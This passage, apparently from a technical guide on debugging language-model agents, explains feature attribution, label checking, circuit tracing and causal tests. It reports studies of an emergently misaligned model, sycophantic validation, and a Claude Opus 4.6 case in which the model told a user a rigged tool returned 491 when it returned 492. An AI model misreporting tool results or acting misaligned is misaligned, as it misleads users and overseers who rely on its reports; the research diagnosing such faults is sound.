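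Because the formula subtracts each feature's average activation, the "car listings" feature's activation of 8 would count as only 1 if its average across all prompts were 7, and its attribution would fall from 0.4 to 0.05. The formula also skips the SAE's encoder and measures the activation directly along each feature's direction, so a feature can receive some attribution even where the SAE lists it as inactive.

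Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta$ over the tokens of the prompt. They do this for a bad completion and for a good completion of the same prompt, take the difference, and average it over many such pairs. Because a model can't look ahead, its activations on the prompt are identical for both completions. Only the gradients differ:

$$\Delta_i = -\,\text{mean}_t\Big[\big((g_t^{\,\text{bad}} - g_t^{\,\text{good}})\cdot d_i\big)\,\big((a_t-\bar a)\cdot d_i\big)\Big]$$

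Anything that makes both completions more likely, such as a feature for writing fluent English, largely cancels out. This leaves the parts of the model's state after reading the prompt that favoured the bad completion over the good one. They don't explain why the model gave the bad answer on one attempt and the good answer on another, because that difference came from random sampling.

They tested the method on two faulty models. One had become broadly misaligned after learning from inaccurate health information, and they collected 35 pairs of its completions. The other sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it shouldn't have, and they collected 148 pairs from it. For each model, they selected the 100 features with the largest attribution difference. For comparison, they also selected the 100 features with the largest activation difference between the faulty model and a separate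 well-behaved one.

Dupre la Tour and Mossing tested each feature by subtracting it from the faulty model to see if it behaved better, and adding it to the well-behaved model to see if it behaved worse. GPT-5 graded the misalignment answers. For both faults, more of the features chosen by attribution than by activation difference could change the behaviour in either direction, and the average change was larger. They didn't find this surprising, since attribution, unlike activation difference, is designed to find features that affect the output.

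Many of the top features for the misaligned model had directions close to words such as "outrage", "fraudulent", "hacker" and "satan". Surprisingly, the same feature ranked first for both faults. It also had the strongest steering effect, and adding it increased misalignment by 53% in one case and undesirable validation by 40% in the other.

They worked out what this feature represented from several kinds of evidence. The words it makes more likely include "outrage", "screaming" and "unacceptable". GPT-5 described the passages that activate it most as long political argument. When they turned the feature up, the model wrote aggressive and inflammatory text. They named it the "provocative" feature. An investigator who had looked only at the passages would have called it something like "political commentary" and probably dismissed it.

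The method is easy to apply to an agent's step that an investigator has already resampled, although neither case study involved an agent. If the CarMax agent invents a search box in some replies and clicks "Shop" in others, the investigator can pair the two kinds of reply. Grading is also easier, because the harness can check whether an action is on the list.

### How far to trust an attribution

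Attribution assumes that the effect per unit stays the same from the feature's current strength down to its baseline. Dupre la Tour and Mossing note that this fails badly on the flat part of an S-shaped curve. Suppose the probability of a faulty action is $1/(1+e^{-(f-4)})$ and the feature $f$ is at 8. The probability is 0.98 and the slope is 0.018, so the attribution is 8 × 0.018 ≈ 0.14. But setting the feature to zero would reduce the probability to 0.02, a fall of 0.96. The attribution is far too low because small changes in the feature barely affect the probability when the feature is at 8. Averaging the slope at several strengths between 0 and 8 (a method called integrated gradients) largely fixes this, but requires more passes through the model.

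The approximation seems accurate in ordinary cases. Guo and colleagues compared its predictions with the effects of removing single features from four open models. When removal had any effect, attribution predicted the direction correctly in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a linear probe, which reflects how the feature and the output vary together, were correct in 17% to 35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because predictions of no change counted as wrong. In steering tests, attribution was still accurate for most features when the step was as large as the feature's highest observed activation, but it was inaccurate for most at five times that size.

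One of their examples shows that an association can be misleading. Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the continuation of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Removing the feature that a statistical ranking placed first hardly changes this probability, while removing the feature ranked 23rd raises it to 0.403. They chose this example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

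The activation factor in the product also matters. Tiwari and colleagues told Gemma 2 9B to answer true-or-false questions deceptively, removed 16 features at a time, and counted how many answers flipped.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers that flipped |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.8% |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% |
| Closest to the direction of a truth probe | 6.1% |
| High on both gradient and closeness to the probe | 12.1% |
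| Contribution to the probe, counting activation | 17.6% |

A feature with a large gradient could change the answer if it were active, but many such features are inactive. Taking activation into account nearly tripled the effect of the probe-based choice. Tiwari and colleagues didn't test the product of gradient and activation, so this result supports attribution only indirectly.

### Reading the labels

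The investigator now has a short list of feature numbers and needs to know what each feature represents. Most people start with automatic labels, often on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. Researchers usually score a label by giving it to another language model and testing how well that model can predict when the feature activates. Delphi, a labelling tool from the research group EleutherAI, uses two such tests. In detection, the model predicts which passages activate the feature. In fuzzing, it judges whether the tokens highlighted in a passage are the ones that activate the feature.

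Parkhamchuk and Payne checked Delphi's labels for the first 50 features of a Gemma 2 SAE by hand, and 19 of them (38%) failed. Seven were too broad or too narrow. Another seven described the text that activates the feature, even though the feature's main role was to predict what comes next. Three were unclear or far too long, and two were wrong. For example, Delphi labelled a feature that responds to tokens ending in "u" as "short substrings".

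The seven labels that missed a feature's role in the output are probably the most troublesome for debugging. A feature that pushes an agent towards typing into a search box could have a label that describes the text that tends to come before search boxes. It helps to check which words the feature makes more likely, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did.

Other labels are wrong because nobody tested them on new text. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that Neuronpedia labels as web development instructions. Text written to fit that label didn't activate the feature at all, and it turned out to concern the programming language Dart. Another label, "third-person singular verbs", belonged to a feature for the word "Hates" in film titles.

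Some features may have no good label. In *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), three interpretability researchers each judged the labels of around 100 features from Gemma 2 9B, and a classifier extended their judgements to the rest of a set of 16,384. By this estimate, 45% to 51% of the features had adequate labels, and 43% to 46% were noisy, meaning they responded to such a mixture of text that no label would fit. The exact shares are uncertain, because the classifier often disagreed with a more careful review. But all three researchers found that noisy features were a bigger problem than bad labels, and a better labeller can't fix a noisy feature. Automatic scores are a poor safeguard, since a baseline that relied on them alone classed 58% of the noisy features as well explained.

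A feature with an accurate label can also fail to respond to some inputs that the label covers. One in the same study responds to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which has its own feature. A concept may therefore be present on a failing step even if its feature is inactive.

### Do agents write better labels?

Several groups have built agents that test their own labels by writing new text, measuring whether the feature responds, and revising the label. In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared their agent's labels with Neuronpedia's. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature as English contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", got no response, and narrowed the label to "can't". The team also asked a model to write sentences from each label and counted how many strongly activated the feature. Averaged over the 12 model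 layers they tested, 30% of sentences did so with Neuronpedia's labels and 59% with the agent's, though they tested only ten features per layer.

Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's agent produced a label that beat the original for 64% to 83% of features, depending on which language model it used. These rates are less impressive than they look because the original was compared with as many as four revisions. With four, a revision would win 80% of the time even if all five labels were equally good.

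Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent did no better than Delphi, averaging 81.6% on the automatic scores over 27 features, against Delphi's 83.8%. Human experts, who could test prompts and steer the model, scored only 67.6%. This is probably because the scores reward short, simple labels. For one feature, Delphi's label "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection. A human label that also covered "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%, although it described the feature more completely.

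So agents that test their labels do seem to write better ones when the labels are judged by whether new text activates the feature, which is the more relevant test for debugging. Parkhamchuk and Payne's agent cost between $0.39 and $1.70 per feature, which is expensive for a whole dictionary but cheap for the 20 features at the top of a ranking. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how agents use tools, sensibly treats labels as brief aids to the reader and uses Neuronpedia's descriptions only as a cross-check.

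Reading the example passages before the label also helps. One researcher in Kim and colleagues' study tended to read the labels first and later had to reverse three judgements. The passages should include some where the feature is about as active as it was on the failing step, because labels fit weak activations less well. By Parkhamchuk and Payne's count, weaker activations make up over 98% of the total.

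### Forming a hypothesis

A useful hypothesis specifies the feature, the tokens where it is active, its effect on the output, and an edit that should change the output. A feature's label and high attribution don't explain the output on their own.

Suppose attribution on the CarMax step gives the top rank to a feature that responds to search controls on web pages and makes the word "search" more likely. If the feature is active on the "Shop" entry in the action list, the model may have misread that entry, and renaming the entry should weaken the feature. If the feature is already active on the task description, before the model has read the list, a learned expectation is more plausible. If it is active mainly on the sample selectors borrowed from other sites, the prompt is the first thing to change.

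## How is a faulty output traced back through a circuit?

A ranked list of features might show that a "search box" feature made the CarMax agent's faulty action more likely. It can't show what activated that feature, and the right fix depends on the cause. The list may also count the same effect twice. If a "car shopping" feature in an early layer activates the "search box" feature in a later one, attribution assigns the same effect to both.

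Circuit tracing is a method for finding the connections between features, working back from the output to the words of the prompt. The method described here comes from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It produces an attribution graph, which is a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on one particular prompt.

### Replacing the feed-forward layers

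SAE features are hard to connect into a circuit. An SAE describes the activation at one point in the model, and there is usually an MLP between two such points. The MLP's response to one feature depends on which other features are active, so that feature's effect on a later one varies from input to input.

A transcoder avoids this problem. Like an SAE, it has an encoder, a sparse list of features and a decoder, but researchers train it to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. It can then stand in for the MLP. Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, whose features each read from one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

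$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{enc}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell})$$

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ holds the feature activations, and $\hat y^\ell$ is the estimate of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

Letting each transcoder feature write to several layers makes the graphs shorter, because models often repeat the same information layer after layer. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", transcoders that each covered a single layer produced a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer version merged them into features at the first layer. In the longer graph, however, Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other, and if the real model does this too, the shorter graph leaves it out.

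The team trained transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's production models. When they replaced all the small model's MLPs with their largest transcoder, the most likely next token stayed the same on about half of the test prompts. That wasn't accurate enough to explain a particular output, so they built a corrected version, called the local replacement model, for each prompt they studied.

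The local replacement model corrects the transcoder's estimate at every token and layer by adding back its difference from the MLP's real output. It also copies the attention patterns (how much each token draws on each earlier one) and the factors that rescale activations between layers from the original model's run on the prompt, and holds them fixed. Its activations and output then match the original's exactly on that prompt. The match is guaranteed by construction, so it isn't evidence that the two models compute the answer in the same way.

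### Drawing the edges

With the MLPs replaced and the attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is linear. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the weight

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} (d_s^{\,\ell})^{T} J_{\ell}\; e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation, $d_s^{\,\ell}$ is the direction it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction the target reads. $J_\ell$ collects all the direct routes between the two, through the residual stream and the fixed attention. So $w_{s \to t}$ is how much one unit of the source adds to the target, and a feature's incoming edges add up to its activation before the threshold.

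The graph also has nodes for the prompt's tokens, the likely output tokens, and the corrections that the researchers added back, which are called error nodes. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the CarMax agent is about to write "type". A "car shopping" feature is active on the task description at strength 4, and a "Shop link" feature is active on the action list at strength 3. A "search box" feature is active on the last token.

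| Source | Edge to "search box" | Edge to the score of "type" |
|---|---|---|
| "car shopping" | 4 × 0.6 = 2.4 | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| "Shop link" | 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 | 3 × (−0.2) = −0.6 |
| "search box" | – | 3 × 1.0 = 3.0 |
| Error nodes | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The "car shopping" feature directly adds only 0.4 to the output score. But it also supplies 2.4 of the 3.0 units of "search box", and each unit adds 1.0 to the score, so the total effect of "car shopping" is 0.4 + 2.4 = 2.8. The total for "Shop link" is −0.6 + 0.3 = −0.3. On these numbers, the agent expected a search box because of the task and didn't mistake the "Shop" entry for one.

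An investigator can also test the graph's predictions. According to the graph, removing "car shopping" should reduce the score from 3.0 to 0.2. But if the "search box" feature has a threshold of 1, the removal would lower its input to 0.6 and switch it off completely, and the score would drop to −0.4. Like other attributions, edges predict the effects of small changes better than those of large ones.

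### Pruning, grouping and checking

A real graph has around a hundred active features per token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The software therefore prunes it, keeping the nodes with the most influence on the output. It takes the absolute value of every edge, scales each node's incoming edges so that they sum to 1, and puts the results in a matrix $A$. The influence of every node on every other, along paths of any length, is then

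$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

In the CarMax example, "car shopping" has a direct share of 0.4/4.2 and an indirect share of (3.0/4.2) × (2.4/3.0), which add up to an influence of 0.67. Influence ignores signs, so "shop link" gets 0.21 even though its total effect was slightly against the faulty action. With the default settings, pruning removes about 90% of the nodes, and the remaining graph explains about 20% less of the behaviour.

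The result can still have hundreds of nodes, so the investigator groups related features by hand into supernodes. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' examples, the model has to complete an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group". Three features respond to "Digital" with different capitalization and in different contexts, but only the word's first letter matters here, so they form one supernode. The team tried automatic grouping, but no method worked for all their examples. An investigator grouping by hand may choose groups that fit the explanation they expected.

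A graph is therefore a hypothesis to test on the original model. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) labelled and grouped the graph's features before running such tests. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", as well as a more direct path. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but barely changed "say a capital". Replacing the "Texas" features with "California" features from a similar prompt about Oakland made the model answer "Sacramento".

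Some of these tests are easier to pass than they look. If a graph contains a direct edge between two features, suppressing the first while the attention stays fixed will almost certainly weaken the second. Changes in the model's output are better evidence. Researchers often have to push a feature to a negative multiple of its normal strength to change the output, because setting it to zero isn't enough. Ameisen and colleagues suspect this is because their features capture only part of each mechanism.

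Across 20 prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the second feature of removing the first. The same disturbance to the real model and the replacement produced similar changes one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction). The discrepancies compounded over further layers, so a short path through a graph is more trustworthy than a long one.

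### A tool that returned 492

Anthropic used this kind of graph to investigate a fault in Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it. An automated audit had found that the model sometimes misreported tool results that were wrong or surprising, usually by claiming that the tool had returned the expected result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) works through one case. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) adds details of the set-up.

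The user gives the model a simple arithmetic problem and asks it to use a code tool. The correct answer is 491, but the investigators rigged the tool to return 492. According to the system prompt, users can't see tool outputs, and the model must report them accurately. The model calls the tool, receives 492, and tells the user the result was 491.

The log shows the mismatch but not the reason for it. The model might have lied about the tool or taken its answer from somewhere else. Lying seemed plausible at first because SAE features related to bugs and deception were active in the transcript.

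The investigators then computed an attribution graph for the reported answer and found two competing paths:

- One path started from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's result and favoured 492.
- The other started from an "ends in 91" feature on the user's question and favoured 491. That feature was active before the model had called the tool.

The model had worked out the sum while reading the problem. When it wrote its report, it relied more on this answer than on the tool's result.

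The timing of the deception features fits this account, because they became active on tokens after the model had written the corrected answer, too late to have caused it. The model does seem to have detected the mismatch by then. When the investigators had it continue the conversation as the user, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?"

Here the edges changed the diagnosis suggested by the list of features, but there is less published evidence than for the Dallas example. Anthropic doesn't report suppressing the "ends in 91" feature to see whether the model would then report 492, and doesn't say how many runs it traced. A simple behavioural test would use sums too hard for the model to do while reading. If the explanation is right, the model should misreport those less often.

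The right fix depends on the diagnosis. If the model is copying its answer from the wrong place, training it not to deceive might do little. A harness that inserts the tool's result directly into the reply would avoid the problem for this kind of task.

Anthropic traced a second fault to the same kind of origin. During training, the model repeatedly calculated that a triangle had an area of 24 but then wrote 48. The graph led from the "48" back to a "say 48" feature that was active on the problem statement. Training had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the correct answer, and the model had apparently memorised it, so the fix is to correct the answer key.

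### Can the shape of a graph reveal an error?

Reading each of these graphs by hand takes considerable time. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a classifier could recognise a wrong reasoning step from the overall shape of its graph.

They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model, and replaced the MLP in each layer with a transcoder. They then built a graph for each step of the model's written reasoning, using the open library *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025). For the classifier, they reduced each graph to summary numbers, such as how many features survived pruning, how active they were, which layers they came from and how densely they were connected. They trained it on steps labelled right or wrong. A program labelled the steps for the arithmetic and true-or-false logic problems.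 For GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems, a larger language model labelled the steps and people reviewed a substantial part of the labels.

The scores below are AUROC, the percent chance that a method ranks a random wrong step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing scores 50. The last column is the share of correct steps that the graph classifier flags when its threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the wrong ones.

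| Task | Graph classifier | Best other method | Right steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92.5 | 76.5 | 37% |
| True-or-false logic | 75.9 | 58.8 | 79% |
| Word problems (GSM8K) | 70.2 | 62.6 | 80% |

Graphs of wrong steps look different from graphs of right ones, while ordinary probes on the model's activations barely detected the errors (53 to 56). But false alarms would be a problem in practice. In a run with 19 right steps and one wrong one, a threshold that catches 95% of errors would also flag about 7 of the right steps at the arithmetic false-alarm rate and 15 at the word-problem rate. An agent developer would probably see something closer to 15, since an agent's reasoning is more like a word problem than a bare sum.

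The patterns that indicated an error differed greatly between tasks, so a developer would probably need labelled errors from their own kind of agent to train a useful classifier.

Zhao and colleagues also used the classifier's analysis to guide changes to the activations of individual transcoder features, and these changes corrected some of the model's faulty reasoning. This is evidence that those features contributed to the errors, and that the graphs contain more than statistical correlates of errors. They describe these experiments as exploratory, so a developer can't infer from them how often such a repair would work. They also think the method requires too much computation to use as a routine check.

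### What the graphs leave out

Holding the attention patterns fixed makes the edges linear, but the graph then can't show why the model drew on one earlier token and ignored another. This gap already matters in the 492 case, where the fault was that the model drew on the wrong number. Ameisen and colleagues give a starker example, a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended. The graph traced the answer "B" to a feature for tokens that follow "(b)", but didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. An agent does something very similar when it picks an action from a list.

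The gap probably matters more with a prompt of tens of thousands of tokens, because finding the relevant passage is a larger part of the task. In July 2025, Anthropic published a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds this information to the graph. Each interaction involves a pair of features, one on the token that is drawing information and one on the token it draws from. With 100 active features per token, a single attention head at the end of a 20,000-token prompt has 100 × 100 × 20,000 = 200 million possible pairs.

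Error nodes can hide the start of a path. When Ameisen and colleagues scrambled the spelling in a request for malware, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused it. They couldn't trace the refusal to its source because nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. They think the text was too unlike what the transcoder usually handles, which could be true of agent prompts too. Long prompts also have far more error nodes, since there is one per token per layer. A 20,000-token prompt in a 32-layer model has 640,000.

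Larger dictionaries reduce the errors, and researchers have tried other designs. For the Opus 4.6 graphs, Anthropic switched from cross-layer transcoders to weakly causal crosscoders, a related kind of dictionary whose features also span several layers.

By default, a graph also omits inactive features, but sometimes a fault occurs because a feature did not activate. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features suppress when it recognises a name. To explain an invented answer, an investigator has to find out why these features were off. Similarly, an agent might invent an action because a feature meaning "not on the list" failed to activate. Investigators usually address this by comparing the faulty prompt with a similar one that works, and adding to the graph any feature that is active on either. If the prompts are long and differ in many places, this could add many irrelevant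 features.

Each graph explains a single output token, but a tool call may contain dozens, and the agent may have made the decision before the call. If the CarMax agent first writes that it will use the search box, a graph for the action will probably lead back mainly to that sentence, which then needs its own graph. An agent that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning could require a long chain of graphs. Resampling from successive points in the reasoning can show where the fault becomes likely and so suggest which token to trace first.

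Tracing a full graph takes roughly one backward pass for each active feature, and each pass takes longer on a longer prompt. Going from 20 tokens to 20,000 means about 1,000 times as many passes, each needing about 1,000 times as much compute, so about a million times the work. Ameisen and colleagues describe a method for long prompts that needs less compute. It starts at the output, traces back only from the most influential nodes found so far, and stops after a set number. The number of passes no longer depends on the length of the prompt. But the method treats everything unexplored as error, so it could miss a cause that consists of many weak influences spread across the prompt.

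In early 2025, Lindsey and colleagues roughly estimated that they got satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they chose to study. They add that their published cases are successes, and that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanism. Many of their examples are only a sentence or two long, so the share could well be lower for longer agent prompts. Aghzal and colleagues attempted circuit discovery in their web agent, but it failed.

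An investigator tracing a faulty output should probably shorten the prompt first. They can delete parts of the page and history, resample to check that the fault still occurs at a similar rate, and trace the smallest version that still fails. The shorter prompt might fail for a different reason, so they need to test any cause they find against the original prompt.

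## How can a cause be told from a correlate?

A feature can top the ranking, have a label that fits the fault, and still not be the cause. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) describes one such feature in detail, along with the tests that showed it was not the cause.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences to complete, such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right next word is "Mary". A program built the sentences by choosing the names, a place and one of eight objects at random. GPT-2 got 239 right (79.7%) and 61 wrong. They then recorded the activations of all 24,576 features of a public SAE at layer 8, averaged over the last three tokens of each prompt, and compared the failures with the successes.

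The feature with the largest difference, number 17,491, averaged 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes (d = 2.93). Neuronpedia labels it as references to cryptographic keys. One of the eight objects was "the keys", and GPT-2 failed on 93.3% of the prompts containing that phrase, compared with 7.5% of the others. A possible explanation was that the phrase activates a feature for the wrong sort of key, and that this feature disrupts the choice of name.

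The explanation did badly in three tests:

- **Ablation.** They subtracted the feature at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts. If it caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the 92.5% on other prompts. It went from 6.7% to 4.4%, which is three right answers before and two after.
- **Raw activations.** A simple classifier predicted failure from the raw activations with an AUROC of 0.929 (0.5 is chance). With the top 100 SAE features it scored 0.927.
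- **New seeds.** They drew new prompts with other random seeds. Over five seeds, the failure rate on "the keys" stayed between 75% and 93%, but feature 17,491 ranked first only once.

The feature seems to simply detect the phrase. It was active on 42 failures and 3 successes, and GPT-2 likewise got 42 "keys" prompts wrong and 3 right. The feature scored 0.839 as a predictor of failure, and searching each prompt for the word "keys" would score 0.838.

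The finding that the phrase itself has an effect still stands. The program chose the objects at random, so comparing them amounts to an experiment, and the comparison doesn't need an SAE. It is still unclear why the phrase matters. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harm may occur before layer 8, or that several features may share the effect. The scoring may also be partly responsible. An answer counted as right only if its first word was the correct name, so "the police" would be a failure. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) used a similar set of prompts and only checked which of the two names GPT-2 small rated higher. By that measure, the model was right every time.

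### Three claims in one

The story about cryptographic keys combined three claims that need different evidence:

1. The feature predicts the fault, meaning it is more active when the fault occurs.
2. Changing the feature changes the fault.
3. The feature explains the fault, meaning that the model normally produces the fault through this feature, in the way the label suggests.

The audit supports only the first. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes a similar division using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of association, intervention and counterfactuals.

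A developer doesn't always need to predict, change and explain a fault. An alarm that flags risky steps only has to predict the fault, and a patch that steers the model while it runs only has to change the faulty behavior. But a developer choosing between renaming the CarMax page's "Shop" entry and retraining the model needs an explanation of the fault.

### Does the feature really predict the fault?

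The raw-activation baseline tests whether the SAE improves prediction. If raw activations predict equally well, the SAE's only advantage is that its features have labels. Neither result shows whether a feature is a cause. A cruder baseline, such as searching for a word or measuring the prompt's length, is also worth trying because it can show what the feature is detecting.

Drawing new prompts guards against a ranking that depends on which prompts happened to be sampled. In the GPT-2 audit, the top feature changed with the seed, but this is less serious than it sounds because the three features that came first with other seeds had ranked second, third and fifth in the original run, with d between 2.78 and 2.90. Several features probably respond to the same phrase, and small differences between samples determine which one ranks first.

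The SAE also depends on a random seed, and the audit used only one SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) describes a way to test the effect of the seed in a model that processes images. The method ablates a feature in one SAE, ablates the closest match in an SAE trained from another seed, and compares the two changes in the model's output. Since the second SAE may split the feature into several, the method also tries combinations of up to eight features.

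Held-out cases are those the investigator didn't use to choose the feature. Munigety trained a small SAE on GPT-2 and found, for each of 16 names, a feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer. On sentences with new names, the most active features were three that the original ranking had missed, not any of the ten most selective.

After the sentences were reworded, the features were still strongly active, but removing (ablating) one cut the right name's lead by an average of 0.42 logits, the model's raw scores, compared with 0.89 for the original wording. An investigator should therefore repeat the ablation on held-out cases, because a feature that still detects the concept may have lost much of its influence.

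### Why can removing a feature show nothing?

If ablating a feature removes the fault, the fault depended on that feature, at least on those prompts. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret. *Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the characters that chat models play, gives two reasons why single-feature ablation often misses real effects. The SAE may have split one concept across several features, so the others still carry it. The model may also recompute the same information at another token. In a preliminary check, removing one feature rarely changed behaviour that the researchers already knew was tied to it.

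Removing more features is a better test for redundancy only if they are relevant to the same prompt. Munigety ablated 15 name features at once, and GPT-2 still chose the right name 98% of the time. This is weak evidence of redundancy, because the top ten features each belonged to a different name, so most of the 15 had little to do with any one prompt.

Other parts of the model can also hide the effect of removing a component. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer, another partly made up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found such compensation in models of various sizes and families. It is usually incomplete, so removing an important component still tends to have a small effect.

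It is tempting to picture backup parts that switch on when something breaks. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a simpler account. They studied four open models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in these core neurons and measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right answer:

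$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is 1 when the core neurons have their normal values, 0 when the difference between true and false is removed, and −1 when it is reversed. Of 81 later components, 52 had a reliably negative slope $\gamma_r$, 16 had a reliably positive one, and 13 had no reliable slope. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, meaning that it opposes the core's signal all the time.

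If a counterweight has $\mathrm{own}_r$ = 1 and $\gamma_r$ = −2, it contributes −1 in a normal run and +1 when the core's signal is removed. If the core was adding 5 to the right answer's score, removing its signal lowers the score by only 3, because the counterweight's contribution rises by 2. The core therefore looks less important than it is. The formula held for one true-or-false task and part of GPT-2's name-choosing circuit, so it may not cover every kind of compensation.

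The same work shows that setting a component to zero may not remove its signal. Suppose a neuron has a value of 10 on true statements and 6 on false ones, so the midpoint, 8, would be neutral. Zero is four times as far from 8 as 6 is, so zeroing the neuron sends an exaggerated "false" signal ($\lambda$ = −4). SAE features are less prone to this because most are already at zero when their concept is absent.

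An investigator who suspects a hidden effect can ablate a group of related features together, at every token where they are active. In the GPT-2 audit, this would mean ablating all the features that respond to "the keys".

### Steering both ways, with a random control

Adding a feature tests something different from removing it. If the feature can cause the fault, adding it to a step that went well should make the fault appear, and backup components are less likely to hide the result than when the feature is removed. For this reason, *Many Are My Names* relies on steering in both directions, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing did. Moghadasi and Ghaderi didn't add feature 17,491 to prompts about a book, at the strength it has on prompts about keys, which would have tested whether it causes failures at all.

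Steering results are easy to overrate, though, because almost any large change to a model's activations changes some answers. Steering in random directions as a control shows how much of the effect comes from the size of the change rather than its direction.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested this on 400 patient messages, 144 of which described a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B flagged only 65 of the hazards, but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from harmless messages with an AUROC of 0.982. They tried to use this information to get the model to flag the hazards it had missed. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through 33,732 labelled concepts.

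| Intervention | Missed hazards fixed | Correct detections broken |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts turned off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts turned off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, top 20 hazard features of an SAE | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction at strength 1 | 7 of 79 | 7 of 65 |
| Qwen, steering vector at strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

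Without the second row, the first would look like a partial success. The effect in the first row also has the wrong sign, since turning hazard concepts off shouldn't help a model notice hazards. The steering vector, which is the average difference in activations between caught and missed hazards, did no better than chance at strength 1. At strength 10 it fixed 24% of the missed cases and broke few others. Basu and colleagues didn't finish the random control at that strength, but at strength 5 the vector fixed more cases than it broke, while a random direction did the opposite.

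Steering the top 20 of the 3,695 SAE features significantly associated with hazards changed nothing, but this is weak evidence against SAEs in general. Basu and colleagues trained their SAE on only 62,662 tokens, and an average of 1,455 features were active on each token, which is not very sparse. Steering random features changed nothing either, so the intervention may have been too weak. The gap between what the model represented internally and what it wrote is also smaller than it looks. The researchers graded replies by searching for keywords, and a better search raised Qwen's detection rate from 45% to 73%.

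The simplest control for a steering experiment is a random direction of equal length. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) adds two stricter controls. One is a direction found by the same method as the real one, but after shuffling the labels on the examples. The other is a direction that disturbs the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real one does. Across four small open models, the real steering directions clearly outperformed all three controls. Outperforming them shows that the particular direction matters, though perhaps for a reason other than the concept it is labeled with.

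The intervention can also do damage that you would miss by testing only for the fault. Raj chose the strongest setting that kept losses on three general benchmarks within a limit, then tested it unchanged on new questions. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the settings still changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit. With a limit of three points, 72.7% did. Some of these also harmed abilities that the three benchmarks didn't cover. For an agent, a sensible check is to apply the same change to a sample of steps that previously went well.

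### Predicting wrong code and fixing it

The first two claims need not both be true, even when both have some support. Tahimic and Cheng (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for features related to whether Gemma 2 2B would write correct Python. They used 1,000 short problems and counted a program as correct if it passed three tests. They read the features at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any code.

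Features for prediction were chosen for the largest difference in average strength between right and wrong programs, relative to the variation in strength. Features for steering were chosen for being active much more often on right programs than on wrong ones, or the reverse.

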